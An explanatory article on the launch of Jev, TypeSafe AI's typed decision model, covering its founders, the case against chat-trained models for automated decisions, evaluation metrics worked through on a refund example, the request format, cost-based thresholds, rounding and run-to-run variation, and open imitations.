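# The launch and early adoption of Jev, TypeSafe AI's decision model

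## TypeSafe, the launch of Jev and the ideas needed to follow it

Jev is an AI model that TypeSafe AI, a start-up in San Francisco, released in early access on 15 September 2026. A program sends Jev text or data and one or more questions, and Jev returns probabilities over answers that the programmer listed in advance, without writing any text. A large language model (LLM) such as GPT or Claude produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a program that needs a decision usually has to extract it from that text. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), a review of 28 papers from the days after the release, uses the term "typed decision model" for any system with an interface like Jev's. In programming, a value's type is the form it must take, such as a whole number or a yes/no.

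Diogo Almeida, Erik Gafni and Sasha Sheng founded TypeSafe in 2024 and ran it in stealth, without a public product, for two years. Almeida is chief executive, Gafni is chief technology officer and Sheng is chief operating officer, according to *Jev CEO* (2026), a profile on the website of AI Engineer, a conference where Almeida spoke. Gafni previously founded Ravel, which applied AI to DNA sequencing, and Sheng was a research engineer at Meta. In 2024, Amazon's cloud business picked TypeSafe for an accelerator that took 80 start-ups from more than 4,700 applicants and offered each up to $1 million in computing credits. TypeSafe's $40 million seed round, led by the venture firm DCVC, came on launch day, as Constantin reported in *The fastest-adopted model on Vercel this year cannot write a word* (2026). In October, TypeSafe announced in *TypeSafe A raises Series AI* (2026) that it had raised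 a further $870 million.

The launch post, Almeida's *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026), is dated 14 September. But Constantin, Tang and Zheng, and AI Engineer all put the release on the 15th. *Beyond Calibration* (2026), an early test of Jev's probabilities, also dates the post to the 15th in its reference list.

Both names in the post's title are borrowed. "System One" comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who divided thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. In *对话Jev创始人* (2026), an interview on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), Almeida called the name the closest fit the company had found, and said he had avoided "decision model" because such models can do more than decide. "Jev" comes from William Stanley Jevons, the nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines had raised Britain's consumption of coal.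 TypeSafe is betting that programmers will likewise buy many more machine judgments if they become cheap enough, including for jobs that nobody would have paid for before.

### Almeida's record at OpenAI

Coverage of the launch focused heavily on Almeida's past, and some of it exaggerated his achievements. The summary line of Daws's *ChatGPT pioneer launches Jev model for programmatic logic* (2026) calls him a "ChatGPT co-inventor". A speaker biography at AI Council, a technical conference, credits him with co-inventing InstructGPT, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and reinforcement learning from human feedback itself.

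The documents support the narrower claim that Almeida was one of the paper's primary authors when OpenAI described InstructGPT, its project to make its GPT-3 model follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) lists him fourth of 20 authors. Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike led the team. The paper traces reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to earlier work, including a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, in which researchers trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs.

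OpenAI (2022) lists Almeida among more than 80 people in the acknowledgements of its ChatGPT announcement, and says the model used the same methods as InstructGPT with slight differences in data collection. He also co-authored the GPT-4 technical report, according to AI Engineer's *Diogo Almeida*. So he was a leading contributor to the research behind ChatGPT and one of many people who worked on ChatGPT itself. His statement in the launch post that he helped build the methods is accurate, though a recording of one of his talks is titled "I made ChatGPT, now I'm building what's next".

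### Assistance and automation

Almeida's argument for Jev is largely an argument against the method used to train InstructGPT, which he worked on. First, OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers to sample prompts and fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers. The contractors then ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its outputs scored well with the reward model. The method worked well enough that the contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

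The procedure, though, strengthens whatever an attentive human reader likes. Almeida opens the launch post by asking why so little work runs without people if models have been superhuman at chat for years. He told Fortune, in Shao's *Jev, an AI for making quick decisions, has been a viral hit* (2026), that he had tried to reason backwards from an economy that AI had already transformed, asking whether most requests to models would come from people typing or from code running on its own. He concluded that code would send the vast majority. Someone using a chat model can read its reply, notice a mistake and ask again, but nobody reads a reply that goes straight into a program.

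OpenAI's training data fits his account. Ouyang and colleagues took their customer prompts from the Playground, a web page where people typed directly to the model, and used none from customers' production software. Of the prompts used for the reward model, 45.6% asked for open-ended writing and 3.5% for classification.

Almeida next argues that preference training punishes visible doubt more readily than confident mistakes, so models learn to sound sure. OpenAI's ChatGPT announcement partly supports this. It gives the lack of any "source of truth" during reinforcement learning as one reason why false but plausible answers were hard to remove. But the InstructGPT paper lists long, hedging answers to simple questions among its model's remaining faults, so human feedback can evidently produce too much hedging as well as too little. Either way, the answer doesn't give a program a usable number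 for the model's uncertainty.

A program needs the probability to decide which answers a person should check. Suppose a model handles 95 of 100 refund requests correctly but doesn't indicate which five it got wrong. The company must then check all 100 or accept the five errors. If the model instead attaches low probabilities to 15 of its answers, and the five errors are among them, a person can check those 15 and accept the other 85. The cut-off for deciding which answers to check is called a threshold, and passing the doubtful cases to a person or a stronger model is called escalation. TypeSafe named its training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions (RLCD) after the aim of producing probabilities that can be used this way.

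Almeida extends the argument to refusals. In the 虎嗅网 interview, he accepted that a public chat product may decline some requests, but he called a refusal inside software a kind of type error because it may break a program several layers away without anyone knowing why. The surrounding program and its author must then provide whatever limits a particular use requires.

TypeSafe AI's *Manifesto* argues the general thesis in economic terms, claiming that today's models already have enough intelligence to create great value and that the bottleneck is the difficulty of building on them. This seems right about what programmers need, but it is a weaker argument for a new class of model, because an ordinary LLM can also produce probabilities and only tests can show whether Jev's are better. Almeida said in the interview that Jev's calibration and reliability still had clear room for improvement.

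### Rules, classifiers and language models

Programs made judgments about text long before Jev. AI Engineer describes an example from TypeSafe's Allie Laabs in which a shop has to judge whether a customer is requesting a refund in a message. Ordinary code then checks that the customer is eligible and applies the refund limit, neither of which requires judgment.

The oldest method is a hand-written rule. A programmer decides, for example, that any message containing "refund" or "money back" counts as a refund request. The rule needs no training data, takes minutes to write, costs almost nothing to run and gives the same answer every time. But it will also flag "I don't want a refund, I want the right size" and miss "please put the £30 back on my card". Each repair adds another rule, and the main expense is the programmer's time, which grows as customers find new ways to phrase things.

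A trained classifier learns from examples instead of following a rule. People label past messages "refund" or "other", and a learning algorithm finds word patterns that distinguish the two groups and uses them to give each new message a score between 0 and 1. Shao notes that email services have filtered spam this way for decades, moving a message to the junk folder when its score crosses a threshold. Such classifiers are fast and cheap to run, but they require work at the start to label the examples and skill to train and test the model. Some of that work must be repeated whenever the shop wants a new category.

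*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of typed decision models, found that a model fine-tuned on local machines with 4,000 or more labels was "non-inferior" to Jev, meaning no worse by more than a set margin. Labelling 4,000 messages at half a minute each takes about 33 hours. That is little work for a company that will ask the same question for years, but too much for a developer trying out an idea in an afternoon. Small models that accept new labels at run time, which existed before Jev, were one answer to this problem.

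The LLM was the more popular answer. A developer describes the categories in plain language, and the model sorts messages zero-shot, without task-specific training or worked examples. To make the reply usable, the developer asks for structured output, a reply in a fixed format, such as a field named "refund" that may hold only "yes" or "no". Early systems requested the format but could not enforce it. Later ones use constrained decoding, in which the software blocks, at every step, any token that would break the format. As Tang and Zheng point out, developers could therefore guarantee well-formed answers before Jev. They also cite evidence that blocking tokens can distort the model's probabilities, and that forcing a bare answer can hurt performance on problems where the model does better by working through intermediate steps.

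A developer can set up the LLM without labels but still needs some to find out whether it works, and pays for every call. According to TypeSafe's launch post, LLMs cost $0.20 to $10 per million input tokens, and output tokens cost about five times as much. At those prices, a shop with a million messages a month would pay between $110 and $5,500, assuming 500 input tokens per message, including instructions, and a ten-token reply. The post also says the strongest models take 3 to 329 seconds to respond. These are a competitor's figures, and a developer can run many calls at once, but a customer waiting at a screen will notice even a three-second delay. TypeSafe advertises Jev at $0.042 per million input tokens, with answers in under half a second.

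An LLM's written answer also carries no probability. A developer can ask the model to state how sure it is, but TypeSafe's post describes such statements as overconfident and inconsistent. The alternative is a label-probability readout. Before an LLM emits a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so a program with access to those numbers can look up the allowed answers and ignore the rest. If "yes" has probability 0.54 and "no" has 0.06, dividing each by their sum, 0.60, gives 90% for yes and 10% for no. Tang and Zheng call this method the closest ancestor of Jev's kind of output. They also list its known weaknesses. The numbers can change with the wording and order of the labels, and in models trained to follow instructions they can fail to match the answer the model would have written.

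TypeSafe is offering a model that users can set up in plain language, as they would an LLM, with a running cost closer to a classifier's and a probability on every answer. Judging that offer takes several measures, because a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Scoring a model on 100 support messages

Suppose the shop gives a model 100 support messages, 20 of which ask for a refund, and the model returns the probability that each message is a refund request. To keep the arithmetic short, assume it returns only four different probabilities.

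| Probability returned | Messages | Real refund requests | Share that are requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 60% | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| 20% | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| 2% | 50 | 0 | 0% |

With a threshold of 50%, the program flags the 25 messages in the top two rows. Fifteen of them are real requests and ten are false alarms. The program misses five real requests in the lower rows. Its accuracy, the share of all messages that it sorts correctly, is 85%, only five points above the 80% that a program would score by never flagging anything.

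Precision and recall avoid this by measuring only how well the program finds refund requests. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are real requests, here 15 of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of real requests that the program flagged, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Moving the threshold raises one and lowers the other. At 80%, the program flags only the top row, so precision rises to 90% and recall falls to 45%.

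F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is 0.67 at the 50% threshold and 0.60 at the 80% threshold. F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a model cannot get a high score by flagging everything or by flagging only one sure case. When there are several categories, researchers often report macro-F1, the unweighted average of the categories' F1 scores. At the 50% threshold, the "other" messages have an F1 of 0.90, so the macro-F1 is 0.78.

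All of these depend on the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen refund request has a higher probability than a randomly chosen other message, with ties counting as half. The 20 requests and 80 other messages form 1,600 pairs. Each of the nine requests in the top row ranks above 79 of the other messages and ties with one; each of the six in the second row ranks above 70 and ties with nine; each of the five in the third ranks above 50 and ties with 20. The total is 1,462.5 out of 1,600, which gives an AUROC of 0.91. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

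AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities. If every probability in the table were halved, AUROC would still be 0.91, but no message would reach the 50% threshold and the program would flag nothing. Calibration is how closely the probabilities match the share of answers that are right, so about 80% of the answers given a probability of 80% should be right. In the table, the 90% and 20% rows are exactly calibrated. The 60% row is overconfident, since only 40% of its messages are requests, and the 2% row is slightly too high.

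Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses this into one figure. It takes the gap between the stated probability and the observed share in each row, weights the gap by the row's share of all messages, and adds up the results:

ECE = 0.10 × 0 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.04

The best possible ECE is zero. Halving all the probabilities would raise the ECE to 0.09. Real models return many different probabilities, so researchers first sort the answers into bands, and the result depends somewhat on how they draw the bands.

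A model can also have a low ECE without being useful. One that returned 20% for every message would have an ECE of exactly zero, because 20 of the 100 are requests, but it would be useless for picking them out, and its AUROC would be 0.5. Small samples can mislead too. If a perfectly calibrated model gave each of fifteen messages a 60% chance of being a request, six or fewer would be requests about one time in ten, so the worst row of the table might be due to chance. An average over several questions can also hide errors in opposite directions. *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for typed decision models, found that the direction of the error differed between questions put to the same model, and recommends correcting each question separately.

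The shop ultimately cares about the cost of mistakes. If a missed refund request costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the program should flag a message whenever 9 × p is greater than 1 − p, where p is the probability of a request, which means whenever p is above 10%. Flagging the top three rows then produces 30 false alarms and no misses, for a cost of 30 in units of one false alarm. The 50% threshold would cost 55, from ten false alarms and five misses at nine each. The saving depends on the third row's probability being accurate. If the model had put those 25 messages at 5%, the same rule would not have flagged them, and the cost would again have been 55.

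*TypedBench* found this kind of failure in a task that assigned priorities to support tickets. When under-prioritising a ticket was costlier than over-prioritising it, acting on the probabilities of the two most accurate models cost more than taking their top answer. With the weaker models, using the probabilities saved money.

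## One request to Jev, step by step

TypeSafe calls the text or data that a program sends to Jev the state. Suppose the shop from the refund example receives this message:

> Order 4821 came today, but you sent the blue jacket and I ordered the green one. Please put the money back on my card. I need something for a wedding on Saturday, so I'll buy one elsewhere.

The shop's program has to determine what the customer wants, whether the shop made a mistake and how urgent the message is. Jev has a question type for each. A Choice picks one option from a list, a Noul gives the probability that the answer to a yes/no question is yes, and a Score places the state on a scale whose levels the programmer describes.

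The shop's request follows the format that Copes (2026) sets out for developers in *A deep dive into Jev, TypeSafe's System One model*. The request is written in JSON, a common notation for passing data between programs.

```
{
  "model": "jev-1.13.0",
  "state": {
    "message": "Order 4821 came today, but you sent ..."
  },
  "questions": {
    "request": {
      "type": "choice",
      "instructions": "What does the customer want in `message`?",
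      "criteria": {
        "refund": "Money back",
        "exchange": "A different item in return",
        "other": "Anything else"
      }
    },
    "wrong_item": {
      "type": "noul",
      "instructions": "Does `message` report that the shop sent the wrong item?"
    },
    "urgency": {
      "type": "score",
      "instructions": "How urgent is `message`?",
      "criteria": [
        "No sign of hurry",
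        "Impatient, but gives no date",
        "Names a day or event that matters",
        "Needs help today"
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The backticks around `message` point Jev to that field, which helps when the state also holds other data, such as an order record. The state can be plain text or a JSON object or list, but Jev doesn't accept images or sound. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* that a Choice can have up to 255 options and a Score can have 2 to 10 levels. The state and the longest question together can total about 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 English words. Only one of their 346,010 requests was too long.

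The "other" option is there because the probabilities in a Choice always add up to 100%. Without it, Jev would have to split the full 100% between "refund" and "exchange" even if the customer had only asked about opening hours. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026) used Jev to answer 27 questions about each of 195,857 Texas police crash reports, with a no-match option in every Choice.

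The names of the options matter too, since Jev reads them along with the descriptions. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, a 2026 test of Jev and two open models like it, found that such models can follow an option's name when its definition says something else. If a shop named an option "refund" but described it as "wants to keep the item", Jev might choose it for a customer who wants a refund. The paper also points out that checking the format of the reply can't catch this mistake, because the wrong option is still a valid one. Deußer and colleagues avoided numbers as option names for a similar reason. In an early version of their test, the name "36" matched the answer to a question about which element has atomic number 36.

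### The reply and the code that uses it

Jev might return the following. The numbers are invented. A real reply also repeats the Score level descriptions and reports how many tokens the request used.

```
{
  "model": "jev-1.13.0",
  "answers": {
    "request": {
      "type": "choice",
      "choice": "refund",
      "probabilities": { "refund": 0.97, "exchange": 0.02, "other": 0.01 },
      "confidence": 0.96
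    },
    "wrong_item": { "type": "noul", "noul": 0.99 },
    "urgency": {
      "type": "score",
      "score": 1.88,
      "probabilities": { "0": 0.02, "1": 0.18, "2": 0.70, "3": 0.10 },
      "confidence": 0.60
    }
  }
}
```

The shop's program then needs only a few lines of ordinary code, here in JavaScript:

```
const { request, wrong_item, urgency } = response.answers

if (request.probabilities.refund > 0.95 &&
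    wrong_item.noul > 0.95 &&
    order.total <= 100) {
  refund(order)
} else {
  sendToPerson(message, urgency.score)
}
```

The program takes the order total from the shop's records. If the jacket cost $60, all three conditions hold and the customer gets a refund. Otherwise the message goes into a queue for the staff, who see the most urgent cases first.

The confidence attached to the Choice comes from a formula in TypeSafe's documentation. For K options, of which the likeliest has probability p_max:

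confidence = (K × p_max − 1) ÷ (K − 1)

The formula gives 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. For the jacket message, it gives (3 × 0.97 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0.955. Jev rounds both the probabilities and the confidence, so a program may receive 0.95 or 0.96. A Noul has no separate confidence because its one number already shows how certain the answer is. A value near 0 means a confident no, and 0.5 favors neither yes nor no.

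Confidence depends on the number of options as well as the top probability, so it is not the chance that the answer is right. A top probability of 0.60 gives a confidence of 0.20 with two options, 0.40 with three and 0.56 with ten. The formula also ignores how the remaining probability is divided. If "refund" had 0.60, the confidence would be the same whether "exchange" had 0.39 or 0.20, although the program could almost rule out "other" in the first case.

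The Score is an average of the levels, each weighted by its probability. Levels start at 0, so the urgency of the message is:

0 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.18 + 2 × 0.70 + 3 × 0.10 = 1.88

The fraction is useful for sorting, since two messages at level 2 can have different scores. But the score is an average, so it doesn't show how the probability is spread across the levels. If Jev gave 50% to level 0 and 50% to level 2, the score would be 1, even though level 1 had a probability of 0%. A shop that must not miss an emergency should therefore check the probability of level 3 as well as the score.

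### Several questions about the same state

Jev answers all the questions in a request in parallel, each without access to the others or their answers. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to the model claims that extra questions barely change the response time. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on confidentiality contracts, each with 17 statements that the contract might support, contradict or not mention. Jev took a median of 1.15 seconds to judge one statement and 1.22 seconds to judge all 17. Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash, which has to write out its answers, took 0.99 seconds for one and 1.86 seconds for all 17. These times include network delay, so they don't measure the speed of either model alone.

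Extra questions do cost money, because TypeSafe charges for input tokens and the questions are part of the input. In the crash study, each question added about 122 tokens, while a typical report took up only about 89. Rafe and Das fitted a simple formula to their token counts:

tokens = 171 + 122 × questions + 0.236 × characters of text

By that formula, three questions about the 190-character jacket message would use about 580 tokens, and a million such requests would cost about $24. Shorter questions would cost less. Adding a question to a request is much cheaper than sending the state again in a separate request, especially when the state is long.

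The answers seem as independent as TypeSafe describes. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which repeated seven political science studies, compared questions sent together with the same questions sent one at a time. The average probability moved by 0.0085. Identical requests differed by 0.0061 within one run and by 0.0120 after a median of 47 minutes, so sending the questions together made no clear difference.

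Because Jev answers each question independently, its answers can contradict each other. Rafe and Das asked whether a driver had suffered a medical episode and, separately, what kind of episode it was. In 189,733 reports Jev put the chance of an episode at 50% or less, yet in 7,577 of those, about 4%, it still picked a kind. Their program ignored the second answer unless the chance of an episode was above 50%. A shop that asks both "Did we send the wrong item?" and "Which item did we send?" needs the same check.

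### Setting a threshold from costs

The 0.95 in the shop's code comes from the price of mistakes. Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop $20, a correct one costs nothing extra, and a member of staff can check a message for $1 and always gets it right. If p is the probability that the refund is correct, acting without a check costs (1 − p) × $20 on average. Acting is cheaper when

(1 − p) × 20 < 1, which means p > 0.95.

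At a probability of 0.97, the shop would lose an average of 60 cents by acting without a check, so a $1 check would cost more than it saves. In general, the threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a check to the cost of a mistake.

The probability has to cover everything the action depends on. The refund is wrong if the customer didn't ask for one or if the shop sent the right jacket. If both answers had a probability of 0.96, each would pass the test in the code, but the chance that at least one was wrong could be as high as 8%, for an expected loss of $1.60. A safer rule is to add the two chances of error and issue the refund only if the total is below 0.05. For the jacket message, the total is 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04, so the refund still goes through.

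Developers can also go wrong by comparing `confidence` with 0.95. With three options, a confidence of 0.95 requires a top probability of about 0.967, so the program would send some messages to staff even when acting on them would be cheaper. A probability of 0.95 corresponds to a confidence of 0.925 with three options and 0.90 with two.

All of this arithmetic depends on the probabilities being accurate. Suppose the shop has 1,000 messages for which Jev puts the chance of a correct refund at 97%, but only 90% of the refunds turn out to be correct. The shop expects 30 mistakes costing $600 and gets 100 mistakes costing $2,000. Having staff check every message would have cost $1,000. Probabilities that are too low also cost the shop money, though less noticeably. If answers given 90% are right 98% of the time, the shop pays $1 for each check when acting without one would have cost 40 cents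 on average.

Raising the threshold doesn't reliably fix this, since the shop wouldn't know how far to raise it. The shop needs a sample of its own messages with known answers, so it can measure how often answers at each probability are right and correct the probabilities to match. Rafe and Das did this with about 2,400 human judgments and cut Jev's calibration error to less than a third of its original value. *TypedBench* recommends making a separate correction for each question.

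### Rounded probabilities and repeated requests

Jev returns probabilities in steps of 0.01. TypeSafe hadn't documented this, and Rafe and Das found it by looking at the output. In 2.4 million answers to yes/no questions, the lowest value was 0.01, and 1.00 appeared only twice. Choice and Score answers can go lower. In *JEV versus LLMs*, 14.8% of their probabilities were exactly zero, probably because Jev rounded down anything below 0.005.

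This hardly matters for a $20 mistake, but for a $1,000 mistake the same formula gives a threshold of 0.999. Only a probability of 1.00 would pass, and almost no Noul would reach it. If Jev rounds to the nearest hundredth, even a reported 1.00 could mean a probability as low as 0.995. The shop would in effect send every such case to a person. That may be the right policy, but Jev wouldn't help the shop relax it.

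Rounding can also inflate estimates of rare events. Suppose 200 of the shop's 100,000 messages threaten legal action, and a developer estimates that number by adding up the Noul probabilities. If no probability can be lower than 0.01, the total will be at least 1,000, five times the true number, even if Jev ranks every message perfectly. Rafe and Das prove that when the lowest possible value, δ, is greater than the true share of cases, ρ, the calibration error is at least δ − ρ. For the legal threats, that is 0.01 − 0.002, or 0.8 percentage points. In the crash reports, 80% of the total for pregnancy came from reports at the minimum value. Counting only the messages above a threshold avoids this problem, but that count has its own errors.

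The same request can also produce a slightly different answer. Zhang and colleagues sent Jev the same questions about 30 contracts twice, and 4 of the 510 labels changed. Among the language models in the same test, Gemini-3.5-Flash changed 16 labels and GPT-5.6-Luna changed 14. But GPT-6-Astra also changed only 4, and two small Qwen models running on the researchers' own hardware changed none, so Jev's stability is good but not unusual. When the researchers reordered the questions, 8 of Jev's labels changed. These included all 4 that had changed when the request was simply repeated, so at least some of the changes were ordinary run-to-run variation.

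When a request is repeated, Jev's probabilities change more often than its decisions. *JEV versus LLMs* repeated 1,000 comparisons, and Jev made the same choice in 98.0% of them but returned exactly the same probabilities in only 40.7%. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested the later version 1.14 on 50 comparisons. No decisions changed, but the probabilities changed by 0.014 on average and by 0.07 at most.

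Changes are therefore most likely for answers close to the threshold. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran the same grading questions five times, with a threshold of 0.5. About 3% of the verdicts on one set of chemistry answers changed at least once, and all of those had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The shop's threshold is 0.95, so a customer whose message scored 0.96 in the morning might not get an automatic refund if the program asked again in the afternoon. The program should save the answer it acted on, along with the version of Jev that gave it. Developers can request "jev-latest", but a threshold tested on version 1.13 may not suit the next version.

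Asking Jev the same question several times and trusting the answers that agree isn't a good way to catch errors, because Jev tends to repeat its mistakes. On 93 further contract questions, Zhang and colleagues collected twelve answers each, varying which other statements Jev could see and which judgments they requested. Jev gave the same answer all twelve times for 84 of the questions, and 17 of those answers were wrong. Taking a majority vote of three answers changed its accuracy from 75.3% to 74.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) used questions that were much harder for Jev, and between 37.5% and 39.3% of them got the same wrong answer in all eight identical requests. Shuffling a question's options changed more answers than repeating the question did, so shuffling is a better way for a developer to find fragile answers.

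### TypeSafe's list of weak spots

TypeSafe keeps a page on the "model jaggedness", or uneven abilities, of jev-1.13. As Deußer and colleagues report, the company lists arithmetic and numerical precision among the weaknesses and warns about long inputs and multi-step problems. It also describes English as Jev's primary language. Jev may struggle with multi-step problems because it cannot write down intermediate results.

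TypeSafe advises developers to leave calculation to code. If the shop accepts returns for 30 days, its program should check whether the customer is still in time, rather than ask Jev, because code will subtract one date from the other correctly every time. Where a number appears only in the text, the developer can put ranges into the descriptions of the options. Rafe and Das described the stages of pregnancy in weeks and months, so Jev only had to match a report to a range.

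For judgments, TypeSafe AI recommends questions that a knowledgeable person could answer within a few seconds. Anything harder should become several questions, with code to combine the answers. The company's example is a start-up's pitch, where a developer would ask separately about the size of the market, whether the technology is feasible and how the product differs from its rivals. The shop could do the same with the priority of a complaint:

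priority = urgency score + 2 × probability that the shop made a mistake

The jacket message gets 1.88 + 2 × 0.99 = 3.86. If the manager later decides the shop's own mistakes should count for less, the developer changes the 2 and leaves the questions alone. Asking Jev directly for "the priority of this complaint" would leave the weighting to the model, where nobody could see it. Splitting the request does require the developer to choose the parts and the weights, and a poor formula will produce poor priorities even if Jev answers each question well.

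Rafe and Das based seven rules for writing their questions on the documented weaknesses. These included avoiding double negatives and references to other questions, and adding exceptions after looking at errors. Jev had been flagging police chases as aggressive behaviour towards other drivers, so they added a sentence to that question to exclude chases and ran 2,000 reports again. Among the 13 reports that mentioned a chase, the number flagged fell from four to one and the average probability from 0.395 to 0.160. The answers to the 14 other yes/no questions matched the earlier run at least 99.75% of the time.

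## What is inside Jev, and the open models built to imitate it

TypeSafe has said little about how Jev produces its probabilities. Almeida's launch post names three components: a new model architecture, a "parallel sampler" that produces all the answers to a request at once, and the RLCD training method. Tang and Zheng quote the company's statement that Jev is "neither small nor an LLM". TypeSafe has described Jev as based on the transformer, the same general type of neural network as GPT and Claude, and has said that its training data is synthetic. For questions with many options, the company says Jev first scores the options independently and then makes an explicit choice.

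TypeSafe has not published Jev's size, its training data, the reward that RLCD uses, or its weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy). Outsiders therefore can't check the statement that Jev is "neither small nor an LLM", which also depends partly on how "LLM" is defined. A company could remove an LLM's ability to write, retrain it to make decisions, and reasonably say the result was no longer an LLM.

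*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey from October, describes Jev as an encoder with bidirectional attention, meaning that the model processes each word using the words before and after it. The survey also says that special markers separate the state from the options. It attributes this description to TypeSafe, but Tang and Zheng, who also worked from the launch post and the company's documentation, list the architecture as unpublished, so the description is best treated as unconfirmed.

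Jev's behavior allows some weaker inferences. It answered 17 questions about a contract in barely more time than one, which suggests that it reads the state once and doesn't write its answers one after another, although network delays could hide a difference. Jev probably also considers the options together. When Tencent's *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* reversed the order of the options in 1,700 exam questions, Jev 1.14 changed its choice in 409 of them, and it lost substantially more correct answers from reordering than from repeating the same request. A model that scored each option without seeing the others would give the same answer in any order. The limit of 255 options might mean that Jev gives each option one of 255 codes, as some imitations do, but 255 is also the largest number that fits in one byte, so the limit may be an ordinary programming choice.

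Version 1.14 came out in October 2026. According to the *Hitchhiker's Guide*, it accepts longer inputs and adds a fourth question type, Box, which returns a confidence and a rectangle around something in an image. The guide says version 1.13 already supported images, although early accounts describe that version as taking only text. *VisualJevBench* (2026), a November test of Jev on images, lists the same four question types. On text, the new version was hardly more accurate in the Tencent test. With the options in their original order, it got 840 of the 1,700 questions wrong, compared with 845 for version 1.13.

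Jev remained closed after the update. The Tencent researchers, who tested both versions, describe the complete architecture and training recipe as proprietary, and *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026), a November comparison of open designs, still calls Jev closed. The best evidence on how such a model can work comes from the open imitations, whose developers published their methods.

### Probabilities from an ordinary language model

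The simplest imitation is a label-probability readout from an existing LLM, with no training at all. The developer lists the options under letters, such as A for refund, B for exchange and C for other, and ends the prompt where the answer should begin. An LLM's token probabilities come from raw scores, called logits, which a function called softmax converts. The readout applies softmax to the allowed letters only:

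p(option j) = exp(z_j ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(z_k ÷ τ)

Here z_j is the logit for option j's letter, the sum runs over the allowed letters, and τ is a constant called the temperature, which is normally 1. If A, B and C have logits of 9, 6 and 5, their exponentials are about 8,103, 403 and 148. Dividing each by their sum gives 93.6% for a refund, 4.7% for an exchange and 1.7% for anything else.

*this-that-model-1.0* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) presents an open model that uses this formula. The paper points out that the formula makes a malformed answer impossible, because the calculation includes only the listed options. The model also needs only one pass through its network, whereas writing an answer takes one pass per token.

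The division discards the total probability of the listed answers. A readout of 90% for "yes" can come from probabilities of 0.54 and 0.06, but also from 0.009 and 0.001, in which case the LLM was almost certain to write something else. A low total can mean that the model has misunderstood the question or that the right answer is missing from the list, so a developer running an open model may want to record the total.

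The temperature is a simple tool for correcting overconfidence. With τ set to 2, the same three logits give 73.6%, 16.4% and 10.0%. The order of the options stays the same, so the model's top answer never changes. Developers fit τ to a sample of questions with known answers. *Intern-Decision* (2026), which presents a family of open decision models, fitted a temperature of 1.99 for the 4-billion-parameter version. On a separate set of 111 hard questions, this reduced the model's calibration error from 0.133 to 0.065 and left its 82 correct answers unchanged.

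A temperature can't correct an LLM's preference for a particular letter or position. The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) describes a method that estimates how much the LLM favors each label regardless of the question, corrects for it, and averages the probabilities over several orderings of the options. The averaging requires the model to read more text, so the readout loses some of the speed that made it attractive.

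### Reading the state once

A transformer stores intermediate results for each token it reads, so it can process later tokens without repeating that work. Suppose a program sends 20 questions of 100 tokens each about a contract of 2,000 tokens. If it sends each question separately with the contract, the model processes 20 × 2,100 = 42,000 tokens. If the model reads the contract once for all the questions, it processes about 2,000 + 20 × 100 = 4,000.

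Cheng and colleagues also save work in the opposite case, where a company asks the same questions about many different states. Their model can read the questions first and store the results for reuse. If a shop has a million messages to sort and its questions take up 360 tokens, the model reads those tokens once instead of a million times.

Guanxu Yu and Yuhang Yao measured how much time their open model for questions about images, Visual Jev, saves by reading an image once for several questions. (It is not a TypeSafe product, though *VisualJevBench* uses the same name for TypeSafe's own model when it handles images.) With 32 questions per image, reading the image once and processing the questions together cut the time per question 8.9-fold compared with asking them one by one, according to Tang and Zheng's review. Processing the questions together without sharing the image was 3.4 times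 slower than doing both. Sharing used more memory, and it slowed the model down when there was only one question.

Tang and Zheng note that any system that reads out label probabilities could in principle use the same methods. Good engineering around a familiar neural network could therefore produce much the same timings as Jev's on several questions. Jev's speed is not evidence that TypeSafe has a new kind of network, though it may have one.

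### Training for honest probabilities

According to the launch post, RLCD optimizes for "epistemically honest probabilities". A standard way to train for these is to use a proper scoring rule, a penalty that is lowest on average when the output probability is the true one. One such rule is the Brier score, which for a yes/no question is the square of the difference between the output probability and the result, counting yes as 1 and no as 0.

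Suppose 70% of messages that look a certain way are real refund requests, and the model gives each of them a probability q. Its penalty is (1 − q)² when the message is a request and q² when it isn't, so the average is:

0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21

The squared term is zero only when q is 0.7, so any other answer increases the penalty. A rule that charged for the plain difference instead of its square would encourage the model to exaggerate:

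| Stated probability | Average Brier penalty | Average plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

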